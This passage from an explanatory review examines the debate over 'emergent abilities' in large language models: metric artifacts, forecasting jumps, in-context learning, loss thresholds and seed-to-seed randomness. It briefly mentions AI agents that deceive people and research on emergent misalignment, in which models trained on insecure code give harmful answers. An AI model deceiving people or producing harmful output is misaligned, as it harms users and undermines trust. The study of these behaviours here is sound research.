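Wei's favorite counterexample is the U-shaped curve, where scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Wei doubts that any metric would make this look smooth or predictable. This is a good argument for exact match, because p^L always rises when p rises, so the metric alone can't turn steady progress into a decline. It is less convincing for multiple choice, where accuracy can fall while the right answer gains probability if a wrong answer gains more.

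Wei also challenged the critics to show that a smooth metric could predict one that jumps, which would make the smooth metric matter a great deal. They would need to use the loss and accuracy of some small models to forecast a large model's loss and convert it into an exact-match score. In 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this.

### Can a smoother metric forecast the jump?

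OpenAI had already had partial success in forecasting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI did this by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is close to the approach recommended in the mirage argument. But this works only when small models sometimes succeed, because there is nothing to extrapolate from a model that never solves a problem.

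Multiple choice is harder still, and Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues helped to explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024). They tracked five model families on each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer, out of everything the model could write, rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, rescaled to add up to 1, the share of questions with such a strong correlation dropped to 40%. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

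Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on how the model distributes probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It answers correctly if it splits the other 0.6 evenly among the wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options for each question, and these can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right answer.

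The Brier score doesn't fix this, because it also depends on the incorrect answer choices. This is a problem for the mirage paper, which defined emergence by sharpness and unpredictability and used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. Later results suggest that changing the metric can remove the sharpness but leave much of the unpredictability.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the hardest case, in which every available model is still near random. They gave small models extra training on the task itself, known as finetuning, and found that the jump then came earlier, in weaker models. More finetuning data moved it earlier still. They described the movement with

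E(D) = k·(log D)^a + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, a and C are constants fitted to the data. To predict the jump without finetuning, they shrank D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. They then removed the best-trained of the small models to see how early the method would have worked:

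| Benchmark | Compute gap the forecast could span |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 3.9× |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× |

Wei had written that some behaviors could not be predicted even from models with half the compute. Snell and colleagues predicted jumps from models with roughly half the compute on two benchmarks and a quarter on the other two. They chose benchmarks on which they knew a jump had occurred, so the results don't show how often the method would predict a jump on a task where scores stay flat. The method also predicts only where the rise begins, not how high the score goes. On a hard programming benchmark, it predicted a jump at about 325 billion parameters for the LLaMA 2 family, but they couldn't check this because the family's largest model has 70 billion.

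Researchers have more recently looked for better signals than average loss. The usual approach converts a model's average loss on ordinary text into a task score with an S-shaped curve, which assumes that the average contains everything relevant. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the curve with a neural network that uses the loss on individual tokens and the model's past scores. One good reason to distrust the average is that Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets led to better scores on a reading test.

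Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run the model on an expert's written solution and record, at each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain its prediction was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. Measures built from these records followed smooth power laws during training and forecast accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of existing methods.

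These results partly meet Wei's challenge. Forecasts can extend far ahead once small models have begun to succeed at a task. For models that still perform at chance, Snell and colleagues could forecast ahead by a factor of two to four, and they needed finetuning to do it.

### Taking the examples out of the prompt

The prompt can change the count as much as the metric can. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined how models perform without solved examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that the study covered four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and 22 tasks. Without the examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing and showed no emergent abilities, except on Hindu knowledge, which mainly tests memory, and nonsense word grammar, which tests a feel for the form of language. Lu and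 colleagues concluded that the apparent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning, and that training on instructions improves scores without producing genuine reasoning.

Wei and colleagues listed one of the two exceptions, Hindu knowledge, among the tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA. They labeled the other, nonsense word grammar, as smoothly improving.

This doesn't make Wei's labels wrong, since Wei and colleagues defined these abilities as things a model can do with few-shot prompting. But dozens of the entries may reflect a single ability, learning from examples. Each task must also require something specific to it, because the tasks emerged at very different sizes, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters within PaLM alone. If in-context learning were all that mattered, they should have emerged at about the same size.

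Berti and colleagues question whether the result is still relevant, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. People now routinely give such models hard problems without solved examples, so the finding can't be extended to language models in general. But these scores come from a few large models and don't show how performance changes with model size. To find out whether the abilities are emergent without examples in Wei's sense, someone would have to run the 22 tasks on small and large models from a recent family.

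## The Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci survey and the experiments behind it

Several of the objections to the mirage paper came from Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, whose survey reviews the whole dispute. They posted it in February 2025 and later revised it to include work from 2026. They found papers by searching for keywords and following citations. A keyword search finds papers that use "emergent" in any sense, which may help explain why the survey covers topics from arithmetic to AI agents that deceive people.

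Berti and colleagues made no count of their own. They refer readers to the appendix of the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues for a list of 137 abilities, but the full list is in Wei's blog post. Their references omit that post, Wei's 2023 replies to critics, Rogers and Luccioni's audit, and Lourie and colleagues' forecasting study.

In the revision, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci adopt the stricter test that Krakauer and colleagues proposed in June 2025, which involves looking for a simpler mechanism inside the network. They say that most of the 137 abilities have not been tested this way. Those abilities are therefore only candidates by their own standard, but the survey still calls them "identified emergent abilities". Its conclusion also still treats unpredictability and large leaps in performance as the essence of emergence.

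One study they cite comes close to passing both the old test and the new one. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave models patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA or ABB. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they found attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that turned the tokens into abstract variables. Other heads continued the pattern and converted the result back into a token. Four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, had no robust version of the first kind of head and did badly on the task. GPT-2 is also older and had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

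### One word for several things

The survey uses "emergent" in at least five ways:

| Topic | Example | Why it counts as emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Three-digit addition | Small models lack it and large ones have it |
| In-context learning | Picking up a task from solved examples | It comes from learning to predict text, with no jump required |
| Reasoning models | Backtracking and checking one's own work | It appears during further training with rewards |
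| Groups of agents | Settling on a shared name for something | The group has it, though no member was given it |
| Harmful behavior | Giving harmful answers after training on insecure code | It develops implicitly, whatever the model's size |

Berti and colleagues say openly at the start of their chapter on harmful behavior that they are separating emergence from model size. They are less careful about reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 83.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 13.4% for GPT-4o, and they conclude from this and similar gaps that planning and self-reflection have become emergent abilities. The improvement is large, but o1 was also trained differently, so the two scores don't form a scaling curve. Test scores also can't show whether a model reflects on its own work.

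The mechanistic test covers more of the table than any other definition, because researchers can look for a mechanism whether or not size matters. It also works fairly well for harmful behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controlled whether it gave harmful answers. Adding the direction to a well-behaved model made up to half its answers harmful, and removing it from misbehaving models cut their harmful answers by 78% to 90%. But this is a tendency that training brought out, and nothing like it appears among the 137. The test also suits groups of agents poorly, because a shared convention depends on how the agents interact and can't be found by looking inside one of them.

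### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Berti and colleagues think the jumps are more than artifacts of the metric, and much of their case rests on one experiment. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether abilities depend on a model's size or on how well it predicts text, as measured by its loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on twelve benchmarks after roughly every 43 billion tokens of training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was many times larger.

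On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose smoothly from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three models stayed near random until their loss fell to about 2.2. Berti and colleagues write that scores then improved abruptly, but the curve climbs gradually, as Du and colleagues describe.

Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If L is the loss and η the threshold, then

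score above guessing = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

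The size threshold depends on how a model is trained. If α is 0.5, η is 2.2, and more training text lowers L∞ from 2.0 to 1.8, the required size falls to a quarter of what it was. Something like this happened on MMLU, where LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with less training computation. Du and colleagues credit LLaMA's larger amount of training text and better filtering. The model sizes in Wei's list therefore partly reflect how developers trained models from 2020 to 2022.

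To test the mirage hypothesis, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer showed the same bend as accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved even before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. Suppose it picks one of four options at random, gives it a probability of 70%, and gives the others 10% each. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it then gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75. The models in the experiment did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

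A smooth Brier curve doesn't by itself show that an ability was growing all along, since the early part of the curve may only show a model becoming less overconfident. It is also still unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Some of the bend in MMLU scores could come from the test's format, because lettered answers can keep scores at chance for hundreds of billions of training tokens. But scores on RACE, a reading test that Du and colleagues prompted in a similar way, improved from the start. They attributed the difference to difficulty. They did not rescore the two mathematics benchmarks, which used exact match.

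A loss threshold of 2.2 means little outside this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, further trained Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text, either alone or with 20% English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same perplexity (calculated from the loss) in the new language, but their benchmark scores differed by up to seven points.

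This means that nobody can tell a model's abilities from its loss alone. But Berti and colleagues go too far when they say that it directly contradicts the loss threshold, since Du and colleagues claimed only that equal loss means equal ability when the training data, the architecture and the tokens are the same.

The mix of training data can also produce a jump by itself. Xinran Gu, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They found that below a certain proportion of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. They found a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in the loss as well as in the number of facts learned.

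### The same recipe with different results

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated each run many times, changing only the seed, the random starting point. On some tasks, the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed, with few in between.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that successful runs score 80%, failed runs score 25%, and larger models are more likely to succeed:

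| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 30.5% | 25% |
| Second | 30% | 41.5% | 25% |
| Third | 60% | 58% | 80% |
| Largest | 90% | 74.5% | 80% |

The average across seeds rises steadily with model size, even though a typical run jumps. A team that trained one model of each size would see a single jump about 71% of the time, but it could fall in any of the three gaps between sizes. About a quarter of the time, the team would see a larger model do worse than a smaller one. Random variation between seeds could therefore produce some of the U-shaped curves that Wei cited against the mirage hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues found a related case on a counting task, where average accuracy fell over some range of sizes although the average among successful runs kept rising.

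In their main experiment, they trained small models on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 seeds at every model size (250 for the counting task). The scaling curve was nearly straight with some seeds and jumped with others. No model succeeded below a minimum size of about three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Above that minimum, successful runs suddenly became possible but were not yet typical. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, while the proportion of successful runs grew gradually.

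So there are two thresholds, the size at which a model *can* learn something and the size at which it usually does. Training a single model at each size will probably reveal only the larger threshold. An ability described as "absent in smaller models" may then be one that small models can learn but that the one trained happened not to.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the sums using the model's highest loss on any single token. That loss can't jump unless the model's probabilities do, so the clusters did not come from exact-match scoring.

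They could not afford to train hundreds of large models from scratch, so they altered existing ones. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to random values, then trained it again on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. With 10%, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around chance or better. The smaller model's clusters at 10% also appeared in its loss on MMLU questions, but not in its overall training loss.

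The successful runs scored 25% or more, and 25% is the score expected from guessing. The failed runs scored near zero because they didn't produce a valid answer. The two clusters therefore differ mostly in whether a model has relearned to reply with one of the options, and only the runs well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. This is good evidence that learning an answer format can be all-or-nothing, but much weaker evidence about learning subjects such as anatomy or world religions.

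A grammar experiment is a cleaner example because the runs in both clusters had learned something. English speakers turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb would instead produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different questions, so they were following neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models followed one rule more consistently, though for some it was the wrong one.

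Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of chance variation in unmodified language models. They used the Pythia family, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model was given a sequence of numbers, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All of the 160-million and 410-million models did, at widely varying points in training, and the larger models learned it earlier on average.

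The probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues found that several attention heads had begun to attend to the relevant earlier numbers. They then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump. Without any more training, that checkpoint could do most of what the later one could.

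This is close to the evidence that Berti and colleagues want, since it identifies a change inside the network and shows that this change produces the ability. But the tasks are tiny, and the main tests use a single prompt each. Baherwani and colleagues note that the timing of the change varies slightly between prompts. A benchmark with thousands of questions averages over many such changes, so its score could rise smoothly even if the model acquired each part of the underlying skill suddenly.

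### Thousands of models from a leaderboard

In *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis*, Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed existing scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, without training any models. The scores covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Scores rose and fell in waves, and the gains became unpredictable above roughly 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

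In an earlier paper, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) describe what appears to be the smaller of the two datasets. For each benchmark, they fitted a flexible curve to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the parameter count, allowing for differences between architectures. They concluded that abilities do not emerge suddenly, because none of the curves began with a flat stretch.

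But they also report that MMLU scores did not increase over the smallest fifth of the models, which run from 10 million to 1.3 billion parameters. That looks very much like a flat stretch over a more than hundredfold range of sizes.

The bigger problem is that a leaderboard mixes models trained in different ways. In the 2024 dataset, 63% of the models were fine-tuned and only 13.5% were plain pretrained models. Fine-tuning can make an ability appear in a weaker model, as Snell and colleagues showed, so a small fine-tuned model may score well on a task where unmodified models from the same family still score at chance. Pooling the families can then hide jumps in each one. For example, if three families each jump from 25% to 70%, the first at 5 billion parameters, the second at 15 billion and the third at 50 billion, their average rises from 25% to 40%, 55% and then 70%, although no model ever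 scored 40% or 55%. Fitting a smooth curve to these averages hides the jumps further.

The leaderboard also provides little evidence about the sizes that matter most for Wei's list. Only about 2% of the models in the 2024 dataset had between 35 and 80 billion parameters, and the largest had 180 billion. Most of the BIG-Bench tasks on the list emerged at 137 billion or more. The data do show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability when training methods vary, which is useful when choosing a model. To find out whether a jump occurs within a model family, researchers have to keep the training method fixed.

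### How the dispute stands in 2026

Recent papers differ on whether emergence is still in dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, gives Wei's definition, then the mirage argument, and says that cross-entropy loss and token probabilities follow smooth, predictable curves as models grow. Baherwani and colleagues, writing in June, take it as known that abilities such as in-context learning emerge abruptly past a certain scale, and ask why. Their results don't fit smooth curves for token probabilities very well, although they measured the jumps during training and not across finished models of different sizes.

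Zhao and colleagues reject part of each side's account. They think individual models really do either learn a skill or fail to, so a better metric won't always smooth the curve. But they also think the size at which one run succeeds is partly luck, so it is a mistake to treat that size as the point where the ability becomes possible. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) reaches a compatible view from the practical side, that better metrics reduce the irregularity of scaling curves but don't remove it.

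That seems the most defensible position, because the choice of metric explains some jumps, as the arithmetic results showed, but the repeated runs show that others remain when the metric changes. Nobody knows how many of the 137 abilities fall into each group. Repeated runs would help, but Zhao and colleagues point out that training a large model from many seeds is prohibitively expensive. Many of the tasks on Wei's list emerged only in the largest PaLM, and a second PaLM trained from a different seed might have produced a somewhat different list.
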